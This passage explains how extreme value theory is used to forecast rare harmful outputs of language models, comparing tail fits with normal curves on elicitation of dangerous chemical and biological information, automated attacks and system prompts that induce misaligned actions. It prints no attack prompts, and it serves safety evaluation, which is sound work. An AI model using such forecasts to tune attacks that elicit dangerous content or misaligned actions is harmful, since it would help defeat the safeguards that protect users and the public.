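The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose tail falls off exponentially. They motivate this choice by analogy with scaling laws for training but do not prove it. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already lie in the tail.

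For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores. The main experiments covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A later experiment tested whether system prompts made a model choose misaligned actions in multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 2 means the estimate was off by a factor of 100.

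| Forecast | Tail fit | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 100 test queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that induce a misaligned action | 1.05 | 4.10 |

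The tail fit had a lower error than the normal curve in every row. With ten times as many test queries, the normal curve's error in the share above a threshold grew from 3.31 to 4.04 orders of magnitude. More data cannot correct the wrong shape, but the forecasts from 1,000 queries also concerned rarer events, which may explain part of the increase. The tail fit is still rough, since its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50.

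The comparison shows that the mean and standard deviation of all the scores are a poor guide to the highest ones. It doesn't show that the scores violate a Gaussian everywhere, because the normal curve also belongs to the Gumbel family in the limit. A straight line is only approximate for normal scores, because the logarithm of their tail probability falls more and more steeply. A line through the points that 1% and 0.1% of a normal distribution exceed would put the one-in-100,000 point at 4.62 standard deviations, but the true value is 4.26. This curvature might explain why, in an experiment on automated attacks, Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts were slightly too high and that the bias grew the further they extrapolated.

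A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also estimates a risk for each query, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the highest risk among n unseen queries. If a single query's risk stays below a threshold τ with probability F(τ), the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if one query in a million exceeds τ, the chance of at least one doing so in a million queries is 63%.

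One could also fit only the tail of the logit gaps in Wu and Hilton's problem, instead of fitting a normal curve to all of them. This would avoid assuming anything about the bulk of the gaps or the joint distribution of the vectors. But estimating a one-in-a-billion probability from 65,536 prompts means extrapolating by a factor of about 15,000, while Jones and colleagues tested factors of up to about 1,000.
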